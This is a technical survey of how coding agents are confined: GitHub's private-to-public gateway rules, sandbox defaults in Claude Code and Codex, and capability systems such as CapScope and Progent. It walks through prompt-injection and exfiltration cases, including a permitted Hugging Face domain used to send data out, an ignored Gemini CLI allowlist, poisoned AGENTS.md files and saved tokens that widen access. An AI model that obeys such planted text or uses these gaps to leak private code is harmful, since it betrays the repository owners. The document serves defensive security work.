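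### The private-to-public rules

GitHub has since corrected this for workflows in public repositories. By 22 September 2026, its official gateway schema, *MCP Gateway Configuration*, described two new rules, both on by default.

The first rule limits reads. If the gateway detects that it is running in a public repository, it restricts the GitHub tools to public repositories, overriding the author's own setting, which may still default to "all". With P as the set of public repositories, the agent can read at most T ∩ P, however broad its token is.

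The second rule limits writes. If the workflow's own repository is public, the gateway treats the destination's secrecy label as empty and ignores the old list of accepted tags. An agent that has picked up any secrecy tag therefore cannot send anything to safe outputs.

If the rules work as GitHub documents them, either would have stopped the GitLost demonstration. The gateway would have blocked the agent from fetching the private README, even with the researchers' extra token. If the private text had reached the agent through another labelled source, the gateway would have blocked the comment. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of these rules.

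The write rule is slightly looser than in the worked example, where the agent's label lists what it may read. The schema calls the agent's tags "accumulated", which suggests that the label grows as the agent reads. An agent allowed to open payroll could then still comment in public if it hadn't yet opened payroll.

An author who wants private text to reach a public repository can use the `private-to-public-flows` setting. The value "allow" turns off both rules, while naming particular MCP servers exempts only those servers from the write rule. According to GitHub, it merged compiler support for the setting on 12 July 2026, and version 1.15.0 of its *MCP Gateway Specification* already contained the settings behind both rules. Neither appears in version 1.14.0's list of gateway settings.

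The compiler rejects the blanket form of the exemption in strict mode, which is the default, so an author must turn off strict mode as well as request the exemption. This is much better than in GitLost, where the workflow received a broad token that did not appear in its file. But an operator can also disable the read rule through an environment variable, and someone who reviews only the workflow file could miss that.

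Noma published GitLost less than a week before the merge, but no known GitHub statement links the two. GitHub had already planned such controls. In a March post, it promised that policies based on whether data was public or private would arrive "in the coming months", and GitHub Next said by 19 June that it intended to stop private data from reaching public destinations. The disclosure may have sped up the work, or the timing may be a coincidence.

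Two kinds of leak still seem possible. The first arises because the write rule depends on the visibility of the repository where the workflow runs, but a workflow can also write to other repositories if its author supplies the necessary credentials, according to GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations*. If a workflow in a private repository opens a pull request in a public one, the schema's description implies that the gateway will treat the destination as private. GitHub may check the real destination later, but the schema doesn't mention such a check.

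The second is a leak from one private repository to another. For private destinations, the gateway still uses the list of accepted tags. Suppose a workflow in the billing repository may read both billing and payroll. If GitHub still fills in the list as it did in April, the agent can copy payroll code into a billing issue, where everyone on the billing team can read it. The original flow rule would have blocked this, since {payroll} is not a subset of {billing}.

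### A triage agent that must read strangers' issues

Suppose a triage agent labels new issues on the public library and points out likely duplicates. The default minimum of "approved" would keep the agent from reading any issue filed by an outsider.

GitHub suggests "unapproved" as the minimum level for community triage. That admits past contributors but excludes people with no association with the repository, who rank lower, at "none". Many first-time bug reporters are probably in that group. Maintainers can lower the minimum to "none" or have someone read each report and label it as safe. The second option is more secure, but the person labeling the reports ends up doing much of the triage.

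With the minimum at "none", planted text from any account that isn't blocked reaches the model, so the integrity filter gives almost no protection. The private-to-public rules are most useful in this case, because if the agent follows a stranger's instructions and tries to open payroll, the gateway denies the request. Of Willison's three conditions, the agent still has exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, but not access to private data.

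The stranger can still make the agent apply a wrong label or post a misleading comment. GitHub advises against applying the output of such workflows without review. A workflow's author can also limit the agent to a few labels and one comment per run, which would keep most of the damage small and easy to reverse.

The same agent is less safe in a private repository, where GitHub sets no automatic minimum and the rule that restricts reads to public repositories doesn't apply. If the company copies customers' emails into private issues and the token covers payroll, a customer's email could steer the agent into reading payroll code. Employees without access to payroll could then see the agent's reply, though the customer could not. To prevent this, the author would need to narrow the token's access or the list of allowed repositories.

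### Comparison with Microsoft's FIDES

GitHub Next mentions that FIDES, a Microsoft research project, takes a similar approach. FIDES also labels data for secrecy and integrity and enforces its policies outside the model. GitHub's integrity filter either removes an issue or passes it to the agent, while FIDES can also store untrusted text under a variable name, so that the main model can refer to it without reading it. If the main model needs information about the text, it can query an isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.

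This would suit the triage agent well, because the isolated model could read a stranger's report and reply with one of five permitted labels. Planted text might make it choose the wrong label, but could not give the main model a new task. The method is less useful when the agent needs the details of the report. To reproduce a bug, for example, the agent has to follow steps that a stranger wrote, which a label cannot convey.

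### Work that spans repositories

Some useful workflows are meant to carry information from one repository to another. In *Automating cross-repo documentation with GitHub Agentic Workflows*, GitHub (2026) describes how the Aspire team, ten people who build developer tools, turns merged product changes into documentation pull requests, which product experts then review. How the rules treat such a workflow depends on which repositories are public.

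| Product code | Where the workflow runs | Documentation | Effect of the documented rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Public repository | Public | Allowed, since nothing carries a secrecy tag |
| Private | Public repository | Public | The gateway refuses to read the code |
| Private | Private repository | Private | Allowed if the author's list and the token cover the code |
| Private | Private repository | Public | The write rule appears not to apply |

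The second row is a problem for a company that keeps its product's code private but publishes the manual. The manual is meant for the public, but a label can't be used to tell a description of a new feature from a copy of the code behind it. The blanket opt-out would make the workflow possible by removing both protections for every run.

Expert review of the pull request doesn't replace these rules, because anyone can read a pull request on a public repository as soon as it opens, as in the Pacman attack. By the time a reviewer notices private code in it, the code is already public. The company could instead run the workflow in a private repository, have the agent propose its draft there, and have a person read the text before publishing it. This takes longer, but the person decides at the point where private information would become public. Microsoft's proposal to interrupt users only for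 consequential actions would require approval at the same point.

Work between private repositories is simpler, but again the workflow's author may not know in advance which repositories the agent will need. If the billing bug involves one the author didn't list, the agent's request fails and someone has to change the workflow.

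## File, process and network limits on the machine where the agent runs

If a developer's laptop already has a copy of the payroll repository, an agent that runs commands there can open it like any other file, even if GitHub's gateway blocks requests for the repository. The operating system has to restrict the agent, usually through a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, processes and network addresses a program can use.

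### What a shell can read

Many developers keep their local copies of repositories in one folder. The agent's commands run with the developer's permissions, so an agent fixing a bug in the billing code can also open the payroll code in the same folder without using a GitHub token. GitHub checked the developer's permission when she downloaded the payroll code, but it doesn't check or record what programs on her laptop read afterwards.

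A developer's home folder holds configuration files and saved credentials. Backslash Security, a security company, tested Codex in its usual mode for local work and found that it could read three such files outside the project. One held keys to Amazon's cloud service, and another held tokens for publishing packages on npm, a registry of JavaScript code. The third was Git's configuration file, which identifies the program that stores the developer's Git credentials and so may lead to them.

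In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found 15 security issues, including file operations outside the project folder. In their default settings, four of the agents let an attacker take data from anywhere on the machine without the user's approval. The researchers withheld the products' names while they reported the flaws to the vendors, so the paper doesn't show which current products still have them.

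### How one saved token adds 39 repositories

Suppose the developer's laptop holds a checkout of the billing repository and no other company code. The agent's GitHub token covers only billing, so the agent can reach only one private repository. A week later, the developer writes a script that backs up 40 of the company's repositories, including billing, and saves the script's token in a text file in her home folder. The agent's settings haven't changed, but any command it runs can now read that file.

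The agent can now open the repositories it could open before, plus those the saved token covers. Billing is in both groups, so the total is 40, and 39 of those have nothing to do with the bug. An operator who checks only the agent's own token would still count one repository. If one of the 39 contains a token for another group of repositories, the agent can reach that group too. The full reachable set includes every repository added by repeating this step until no new credentials turn up.

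The agent can open the other 39 repositories itself only if it can read the token and connect to GitHub. But if it publishes the token, an attacker can open all 40 from another computer, where the laptop's limits don't apply.

A flaw in Codex's cloud service showed how a stolen token can give an attacker access to more code. According to BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*, the flaw exposed the GitHub token that Codex uses on a user's behalf. The service treated the name of a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) as safe, although someone other than the user can choose it. TechRadar reports that BeyondTrust's researchers could use such tokens to move between projects on GitHub. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

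### The default limits in Claude Code and Codex

Both products can run commands in a sandbox. The table compares their defaults on a developer's machine as of mid-2026, based mainly on Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user enables it | On |
| Writes | The working directory and its subfolders | The workspace (the project folder and temporary folders), except protected subfolders such as `.git` |
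| Reads | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | Files across the computer |
| Network | No domain allowed in advance; the user approves each new one | Off |
| Enforcement on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Enforcement on Linux | bubblewrap | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Enforcement on Windows | Only through WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows | Codex's own Windows sandbox, or the Linux one through WSL2 |
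| Child processes | Covered | Covered |

Seatbelt, part of macOS, checks a program's actions against a policy. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex writes a policy for each command and starts the command under it. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the disk, in which everything except the workspace is read-only. Seccomp limits the requests a program can make to the operating system.

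These limits also apply to child processes, the programs that a command starts. If the agent runs a test suite that launches a malicious script, the script cannot write outside the project either. The operating system enforces the limit when the script tries to write, so the protection doesn't depend on the model detecting the script or correctly predicting what it would do.

Neither Anthropic's product nor OpenAI's Codex restricts reads as tightly as writes. Anthropic says its default allows commands to read SSH keys and Amazon credentials. OpenAI's guide is less explicit, but Vaughan's simplified version of the macOS policy allows all file reads, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* also describes read access as broad and write access as confined. Backslash's test is consistent with both accounts.

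The defaults restrict reading less than writing because a build has to read compilers, libraries and settings from all over the disk, while most of its output can go in the project folder. But these defaults also let the agent read the payroll checkout and the backup token. Claude Code's auto-allow mode runs sandboxed commands without asking the user, so the developer may never see a prompt before the agent reads the token. Codex's usual mode asks before a command writes outside the workspace or uses the network, but OpenAI doesn't list reading files outside the workspace as a reason to ask.

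The products also respond differently when the sandbox cannot start or enforce a rule. By default, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, while Codex on macOS refuses to run the command. A company that relies on Claude Code's sandbox should set `failIfUnavailable` to true, which stops Claude Code from starting without the sandbox. Claude Code may also ask the user to let it retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes that option.

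### What an operator must set to restrict reads

An example Claude Code configuration from Anthropic blocks reads of the home folder with `denyRead`, then allows the current project with `allowRead`. Sandboxed commands then can't read the backup token or any checkout elsewhere in the home folder. Checkouts outside the home folder stay readable unless the operator blocks those locations too.

The example has to go in the project's settings file. In the user's own settings, the same relative path refers to Claude Code's configuration folder, so the agent would lose access to the project. Claude Code also combines lists from different settings files, so a developer can add paths to the company's list of readable ones unless an administrator sets `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`.

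Codex has a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta in July 2026. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes one called "workspace-only", which blocks reads everywhere on the disk except the workspace and a minimal set of system folders that common tools need. The operator has to write this profile because the built-in workspace profile does not restrict reads this way.

A profile can also name several project folders. If the developer knows that a bug spans billing and the shared library it depends on, they could list both folders, and commands could read them without gaining access to payroll.

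Codex normally ignores profiles if any configuration file it loads still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, so an operator can easily write a profile that never takes effect. The operator should test the restriction by running a harmless command under the sandbox that tries to read a file outside the workspace. OpenAI provides a command for such tests.

### Tools and processes outside the sandbox

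Claude Code's sandbox covers commands and the programs they start, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. If an operator blocks the backup token only in the sandbox settings, the built-in reading tool may still be able to open it. A `Read` deny rule is safer because it applies to the built-in tool and Claude Code also adds the rule's paths to the sandbox's restrictions.

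Microsoft found that the file-reading tool in Claude Code Action, the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub's automated jobs, could read a job's credentials. The product could remove credentials from the environment of the commands it ran, but it did not apply the same restrictions to the file-reading tool. In version 2.1.128, Anthropic blocked access to the system files involved.

A sandboxed command also inherits Claude Code's environment variables, including any credentials they contain. Anthropic offers a setting that removes its own credentials and those of cloud providers. The documentation doesn't mention GitHub tokens, so an operator shouldn't assume the setting removes them.

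Some programs don't work inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running Docker outside it, and `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, may also need to run outside it on macOS. Programs on the list of exceptions run without the sandbox's limits on files and network. This matters particularly for `gh`, because once a developer has logged in, it can access her repositories.

Local connections to other programs also need limits, because a sandboxed command that can contact Docker's control program can effectively gain access to the whole machine. Codex and Claude Code both let operators choose which local connections to allow, though on Linux Claude Code needs an optional component to block the rest.

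Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, doesn't cover MCP servers. It also doesn't cover hooks, which are commands the harness runs at set points in a session. For operators who want one boundary around everything, Anthropic therefore recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or a broader sandbox. GitHub applies the same idea to automated workflows by putting the agent and its credentials in separate containers.

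### What network limits add

A network limit can stop an agent from sending a file out or using a token to fetch more code, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading files on the disk. In the table, which uses the 40-repository example again, we assume that the home folder holds the only copy of the broad token.

| Limits on every tool the agent uses | Can the agent read the saved token? | Can it open the other 39 repositories? |
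|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Writes limited, network off | Yes | No |
| Writes limited, only GitHub allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Token file blocked, only GitHub allowed | No | No |

Turning off the network gives real protection, but the agent can still put the token in its proposed code, and the developer might publish it without noticing.

The third row is the common case, because an agent usually needs GitHub to download code or deliver its work. A list of permitted domains applies to GitHub as a whole, so it can't allow the billing repository while blocking payroll or a stranger's public repository. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak. Anthropic's built-in filter also doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so an operator who wants to examine the contents must supply a separate proxy that decrypts it.

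In Codex, turning on network access for commands gives them unrestricted outbound access unless the operator also sets rules for permitted domains, so an operator can easily allow more than intended. The web search tool is separate and by default uses an index of saved pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to text that an attacker has just posted.

The Copilot Chat attack showed that a permitted server can relay data to one that isn't permitted. Claude Code later had a related flaw, in which data could leave through the permitted service itself. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the tool that fetches web pages had approval to fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. This approval overrode the operator's own list of allowed tools. An agent under an attacker's control could use the site to send out files or command output. Anthropic fixed the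 flaw in version 2.1.163.

### Novee Security's tests of the vendors' own workflows

The Hugging Face flaw was one of several that Novee Security, which develops AI agents for penetration testing, presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Novee's Elad Meged tested automated workflows in Anthropic, Google and OpenAI repositories, using each vendor's default configurations. Planted text steered the agent in each case, but Meged attributes the vulnerabilities to what the harness treats as trusted.

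| Product | Trust decision that failed | Vendor's fix | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | The harness approved a whole website where strangers can publish | Claude Code 2.1.163, after several earlier patches | 6.0 or 9.1, depending on the version of the scale |
| Gemini CLI | The harness did not enforce the operator's list of allowed commands when it ran them | Gemini CLI 0.39.1, with a stricter trust model for unattended runs | 10.0 |
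| Codex | One stage of a workflow trusted instructions that an earlier stage had left in a shared workspace | Separate stages in OpenAI's own workflow, and documentation calling the file untrusted | None given in published accounts |

The entry for Claude Code Action covers only the last of several findings. Meged told Help Net Security that each of Anthropic's patches closed a specific hole but also changed what counted as safe, which showed him where to look next. In his account, the harness would approve a command because it looked harmless and a later step would publish the output by default, so decisions that were reasonable individually exposed secrets when combined.

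Intruder lists two severity scores for the Hugging Face flaw, 9.1 (critical) under CVSS version 3.1 and 6.0 (medium) under version 4.0. The lower score is based on an attack that requires particular conditions and some user involvement, which fits a developer at a keyboard better than an unattended workflow. But the higher score probably overstates the damage from this flaw alone, because it also counts data tampering, while the advisory describes only a leak.

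Google's guidance told operators to allow only a few safe commands in workflows that read strangers' issues. But according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI ignored the details of that list when set to approve tool calls automatically. An operator who had permitted one harmless command had in effect permitted any command. Meged used the configuration that Google recommended, so an operator who followed the advice would have been exposed in the same way.

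Google's advisory of 24 April 2026 covers a second problem. In unattended runs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded its settings, even when a stranger had supplied the contents. The new version requires the operator to declare the folder trusted. Google credits Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and Meged with reporting the problems.

That change makes the operator's choice visible but doesn't make a stranger's code safe. For untrusted input, Google tells operators to harden the workflow and then declare the folder trusted, so the protection still depends on how well they harden it. Google also warns that some workflows may fail silently after the update, which could tempt operators to allow more commands than they need.

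*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) identifies the shared file for Codex as AGENTS.md, which contains instructions for agents. The sandbox makes some workspace folders read-only, but OpenAI's list of protected paths doesn't include this file, so one stage could change the instructions for the next. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository, but other organisations with similar workflows have to do the same themselves.

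Published accounts of the tests describe stolen credentials but no reads of unrelated private repositories. As in GitLost, what source code could be stolen depends on which tokens the workflow held.

It is also unclear how many organisations had the same exposure. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* counts more than 12,000 public workflows that use Claude Code Action and more than 1,000 that use Gemini's equivalent. Many of those workflows may accept input only from trusted people. Wiz advises operators to assume that prompt injection will succeed wherever an attacker controls the input, and to limit the damage it can do.

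Meged proposes checking trust again whenever a later step uses an earlier result. For example, a harness that correctly classifies a command as read-only should still check again before posting the command's output in public. This would catch the unsafe combination, but only if the later step has information about where the output came from and who will be able to see it.

### Code that runs before the first prompt

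A developer can also lose data before the model has read anything. *Before the first prompt* (Datadog Security Labs, 3 August 2026) showed that a malicious repository could run its own code in Codex or Claude Code once the developer chose to trust the project folder. The developer did not have to type a request or approve a command.

The failure in Codex was letting a trusted project specify an MCP server that starts automatically. In Claude Code, the failure was letting the project's settings influence which program ran when the harness gathered information about the repository. Neither failure involved a decision by the model, so a model that resists every prompt injection would not have helped.

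Codex already had a second safeguard for hooks, which requires the user to review each one before it can run. The MCP server in Datadog's test was not a hook, so it did not go through that review. TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations* describes an earlier flaw of the same general kind, which OpenAI fixed in version 0.23.0. Datadog's researchers argue that a reviewer would have to find every place where a project can specify code to run, while an attacker needs only one.

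The command sandbox probably offers little protection here. It doesn't cover MCP servers, and in Claude Code it applies to commands Claude runs through the shell, while this code runs as the product starts. Code that starts this way may therefore have the developer's full access to neighbouring checkouts and saved tokens, but Datadog does not report testing what its code could read.

Criminals already use related methods. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to open malicious projects, which then ran code through the VS Code editor. In another case, malicious npm packages installed hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project in Claude Code.

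### Disposable environments with only the needed code

Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. A disposable environment is a container or virtual machine created for one task and deleted afterwards.

1. Create a new environment without connecting it to her home folder.
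2. Check out the billing repository and, if the task needs it, the shared library.
3. Provide a token for only those repositories, or remove the token once the code has downloaded.
4. Allow only the network destinations that the build needs.
5. Review the finished change, copy it out and delete the environment.

Payroll and the 40-repository token are not in this environment, so a command cannot read them even if the sandbox fails or someone forgets a deny rule. From the start, the agent can reach little more than the task needs. This protection also covers built-in tools, MCP servers and code that runs before the first prompt, provided they all run inside the environment and have no outside credentials.

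Codex's cloud service works partly this way. It runs tasks in isolated containers, and a setup phase can use the network to install software. OpenAI removes the environment's configured secrets before the agent starts, and the agent has no internet access by default. The branch-name flaw shows that the surrounding service still needs protection, because the service handled a GitHub token that could reach other projects.

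A container is disposable only if no important data remains attached to it. OpenAI's example of a secure development container keeps command history and Codex's configuration between sessions. OpenAI also warns that if someone turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex credentials. A developer who mounts her home folder in the container for convenience gives the agent access to the 40-repository token again.

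The code that the agent needs is still exposed. A full checkout also includes the repository's history, which may contain deleted files and passwords. If the task doesn't require that history, the developer can download only the latest version. If a company keeps all its code in one large repository, she can copy in only the folders the task needs, but this restricts the agent only if the environment has no token for fetching the rest.

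Deleting the disposable environment doesn't make the agent's changes safe to use. OpenAI warns that scripts and build steps written by an agent may later run outside its sandbox. If a steered agent adds malicious code to a build script and the developer runs that script on her laptop, the code can read her other checkouts and the saved token. She should review the changes, then run the first build and tests in the disposable environment too.

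## CapScope: permissions enforced for each agent session

A disposable environment puts the same limits on every agent inside it. If one agent runs the tests and another edits the code, the one running the tests can usually edit the code too, even after it has read a planted instruction in the test output. CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues present in *Authority Is Not a String*, gives each agent its own permissions, which the harness checks before every tool call.

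### Capabilities and principals

In CapScope, a capability is a permission that the harness holds and that text in the model's context cannot create. It combines a type of action with a condition on the target, such as "read any file under `billing/`". A principal is one agent session with its own store of capabilities. When an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent becomes a new principal with its own store.

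Unlike with Hardy's capabilities, the model still refers to a file by its path, and the harness checks that path against the store.

Rules written into the prompt offer weaker protection. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put security rules in the system prompts of coding agents, and harmful execution requests still succeeded 43.6% of the time, down from 67.4% without the rules. They tested openly harmful requests, not planted text.

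CapScope sets its limits before the agent reads any project files. A separate model call, the preflight call, receives only the user's request and the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code in the harness checks this prediction and turns it into a ceiling, the most that any agent may do during the task. The harness then freezes the ceiling. In earlier terms, the ceiling is the granted set for the whole task, and each agent receives some part of it.

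### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an agent fixing the billing bug wants to open a source file.

1. The model requests the reading tool with the path `billing/invoice.py`.
2. The harness intercepts the request before the tool runs. It identifies the action as a read and works out the file's true location, so a link inside `billing/` that points to a payroll file counts as payroll.
3. The harness searches the store of the session that made the request for a read capability that covers this location.
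4. If it finds one, it runs the tool and adds the file's contents to the model's context. Otherwise it blocks the call and sends the model a refusal with the reason.

Bouras and colleagues write a capability as Cap[e, φ], where e is the type of action and φ is a test on the call's arguments. A capability covers a call if the tool performs action e and the arguments pass φ. The harness's decision doesn't depend on why the model made the request.

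### Why a read limit needs a limit on commands

CapScope assigns the effect Read to the reading tool, Write to the writing and editing tools, and Exec to the shell. Exec is the broadest, because a command can also read and write files. If an agent may read only `billing/` but can run any command, it can still print a payroll file outside that directory, because the read limit applies only to the reading tool.

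CapScope therefore restricts commands too. It splits a compound command into parts and checks each one, so permission to run pytest, which runs Python tests, does not cover another program on the same line.

But CapScope always allows commands for reading and finding files, and some of these, such as `grep`, can open files outside the agent's read capabilities. Permitted commands can also run code that opens other files, as pytest does when it loads the project's modules. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope is not a confidentiality mechanism. An operator who wants to keep payroll code from the agent also needs a sandbox that limits what commands can read.

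### A bug fix confined to one directory

Suppose a company keeps its billing code, payroll code and a shared library in three directories of one repository. A developer asks an agent to fix a rounding error in invoices. The ceiling allows agents to read and write `billing/` and run its tests.

The parent agent, called the orchestrator, can read `billing/` and assigns the rest of the work. It gives one sub-agent, the runner, permission to read and run the tests. Another, the patcher, may read and write `billing/`. This example assumes that a sandbox closes the gap in the command rules.

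| Agent and request | Matching capability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator reads `billing/invoice.py` | Read `billing/` | Allowed |
| The orchestrator follows a planted comment and tries to read `payroll/rates.py` | None | Refused |
| The orchestrator tries to read `shared/rounding.py`, which contains the error | None | Refused unless the user approves |
| The runner tries to edit `billing/invoice.py` | None | Refused |
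| The patcher edits `billing/invoice.py` | Write `billing/` | Allowed |

The harness treats the payroll file and the shared library the same way because both are outside the ceiling, and it cannot detect that the fix depends on the library. If the operator has enabled approval, the harness can prompt the user to add one capability, such as permission to read `shared/rounding.py`. The model cannot approve its own request, but a user who approves requests out of habit might also approve the payroll read.

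To create the runner, the orchestrator proposes a list of capabilities, and the harness keeps only those that fit within the ceiling. A proposed capability with test φ′ fits if the ceiling contains one for the same effect whose test φ accepts everything φ′ accepts, that is, φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for every argument a. The orchestrator can therefore narrow a permission for `billing/` to `billing/tests/`, but cannot widen one for `billing/tests/` to `billing/`.

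This split helps against the doctored test described earlier, which prints a note asking for the attacker's signing key. The runner reads the note and may try to make the edit, but it has no write capability. If all the agents shared one policy, it would have to allow edits for the patcher, and the runner could then make the attacker's edit.

The orchestrator can grant capabilities that it doesn't hold itself, unlike sub-agents, which can pass on only what they have. For example, an orchestrator limited to reading can create a patcher that can write, as long as the ceiling allows it. The orchestrator also reads project files, so planted text can influence which capabilities it grants.

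The version that Bouras and colleagues tested also gave every agent read access to the whole repository by default, so the payroll read in this example would have succeeded. The design supports the example's narrower read limits, but the experiment did not test them.

### The evaluation

Bouras and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2026 on Pi, an open-source coding agent, using the model qwen3.5-flash. They prepared five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing set of tests. Each repair involved an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher, and a verifier that reran the tests.

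The researchers planted instructions in the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. An agent that followed them would run a program in the project or write to a project file. Either action would be plausible in some other maintenance task, but neither was needed for the repair. An attack counted as successful if it left a particular marker on the disk.

The researchers compared CapScope with three alternatives. They ran every combination of task, location and permission system three times, for a total of 300 runs.

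| Permissions | Successful attacks | Completed repairs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 (63%) | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 (61%) | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| A policy written for the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 (44%) | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 (4%) | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it covered familiar dangers, such as deleting everything or opening a folder of login keys, while the attacks used ordinary project operations. The shared policy helped, but it still gave the agent that read the planted text every permission the task required.

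CapScope's low rate depended on the harness blocking attacks that the model didn't resist. An agent attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness blocked every attempt in 31 of those 34. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the orchestrator normally reads. The shared policy let through attacks from all five places, including 11 of the 15 in AGENTS.md.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two runs, the preflight call left out the write permission the repair needed. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit, but the orchestrator did not pass it to an agent that could write. The remaining three passed their tests but hit the 900-second time limit, which the researchers counted as failure.

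The mean time with CapScope was more than double the mean with no limits. Five slow runs account for part of the increase, and CapScope's median was lower, at 208 seconds. Agents often retried refused actions, which added model calls. A user watching the session could have stopped those retries, but the experiment had no user. Every run contained an attack, so the results do not show how much CapScope slows ordinary work.

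### What the design guarantees

The rules guarantee that no tool call takes effect unless the calling agent has a capability that covers it. Every capability comes from the ceiling or from the user's later approval. This holds for any model and any planted text, as long as every call goes through the harness, the checks on paths and commands are correct, and the preflight call receives no text from an attacker.

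The last condition is the weakest because the preflight call receives the names of the project's files, and a contributor could put an instruction in one. Bouras and colleagues left this possibility out of their evaluation.

The guarantee does not cover the choice of permissions. The preflight call may set the ceiling too high, or the orchestrator may give a sub-agent more access than it needs. The remaining successful attacks all stayed within the ceiling, and Bouras and colleagues attribute their success to grants that were too broad or that planted text had influenced.

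The 4% attack success rate comes from five small repairs and one model, and it could be higher for a larger task that allows more permissions. The experiment provides good evidence that separate permissions reduce unwanted changes. It did not test how well they prevent out-of-scope reads, because the attacks involved only writing files and running programs, and the agents could read the whole repository anyway.

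### Stating the needed set in advance

CapScope needs an accurate prediction of which files a task requires before any agent has looked at the code. With ordinary software, a developer knows what the program does and can list the files it should use. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a general-purpose agent has no developer who can do this. The agent may be asked to do almost anything, and the user who sets the task may know little about security.

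Fixed, narrow limits can keep an agent from finishing its task when the prediction is wrong. Santos-Grueiro measured this in *Lingering Authority* (2026) using PORTICO, a system that controls which files and tools a coding agent can use at each point in a task. Many of the 37 small coding tasks required something outside the initial limits, just as the billing fix requires the shared library. The agent completed 21% of its runs when those limits stayed fixed and 97% with a broad list of permitted tools.

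A model can infer the limits from the task description, but it sometimes allows too much and sometimes too little. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) asked two models to choose from 15 permissions, such as reading a database, for each of 100 office tasks.

| Model | Tasks missing a needed permission | Tasks given an unnecessary permission |
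|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for this job | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples | 11% | 42% |

The model that blocked less legitimate work also granted more unnecessary access. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use: a model had to omit needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any setting he tried.

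Choosing files for a coding task could be harder than choosing among 15 permissions, because a large repository has thousands of files. CapScope's preflight call can use the file names, and it left out a necessary write permission in only two of 75 runs. But the projects were small, and the experiment could not reveal a missing read permission because reads were allowed by default. In a large repository, a name like `rounding.py` does not show that invoices depend on the file.

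### Widening access during the run

An agent that discovers it needs the shared library could ask for access then. But planted text can prompt the same request, so something other than the agent has to decide whether to grant it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write an initial policy from the user's task and propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical rules, determines whether each change would allow any call that the current policy blocks. The system automatically applies changes that only narrow access. Unlike CapScope's preflight call, the model that proposes changes can read text from an attacker, but it cannot widen access without approval.

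On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every request for wider access approved automatically. With a person reviewing the policies, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of the policy changes widened access, so a reviewer might not receive many requests. These results are less relevant to source code because the researchers let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, which still required someone to decide which reads were harmless.

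PORTICO also lets the agent request more access, but only under rules written before the task began. For the billing fix, the rules might allow requests for `shared/rounding.py` but never for payroll. With these requests enabled, the agent completed 87% of the runs on the 37 tasks, up from 21%, and never took an action that the rules prohibited. The violation count includes reads of forbidden files, so it is more relevant to out-of-scope reads than CapScope's results are. But the same rules determined what the system blocked and what counted as a violation, so the result cannot show whether the rules were right.

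Someone therefore still has to anticipate that the fix might involve the shared library. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the rules take to write or whether two people would write the same ones.

PORTICO also withdraws the extra access when the reason for it ends, for example when the tests pass. In ten runs where the agent later tried to reread a file, PORTICO blocked it every time, while a version that never withdrew access allowed all ten. Withdrawing access protects against later reads and edits, but anything the agent has already read remains in its context. Early withdrawal can also interrupt legitimate work. In additional tests on real projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with withdrawal and all 42 without it.

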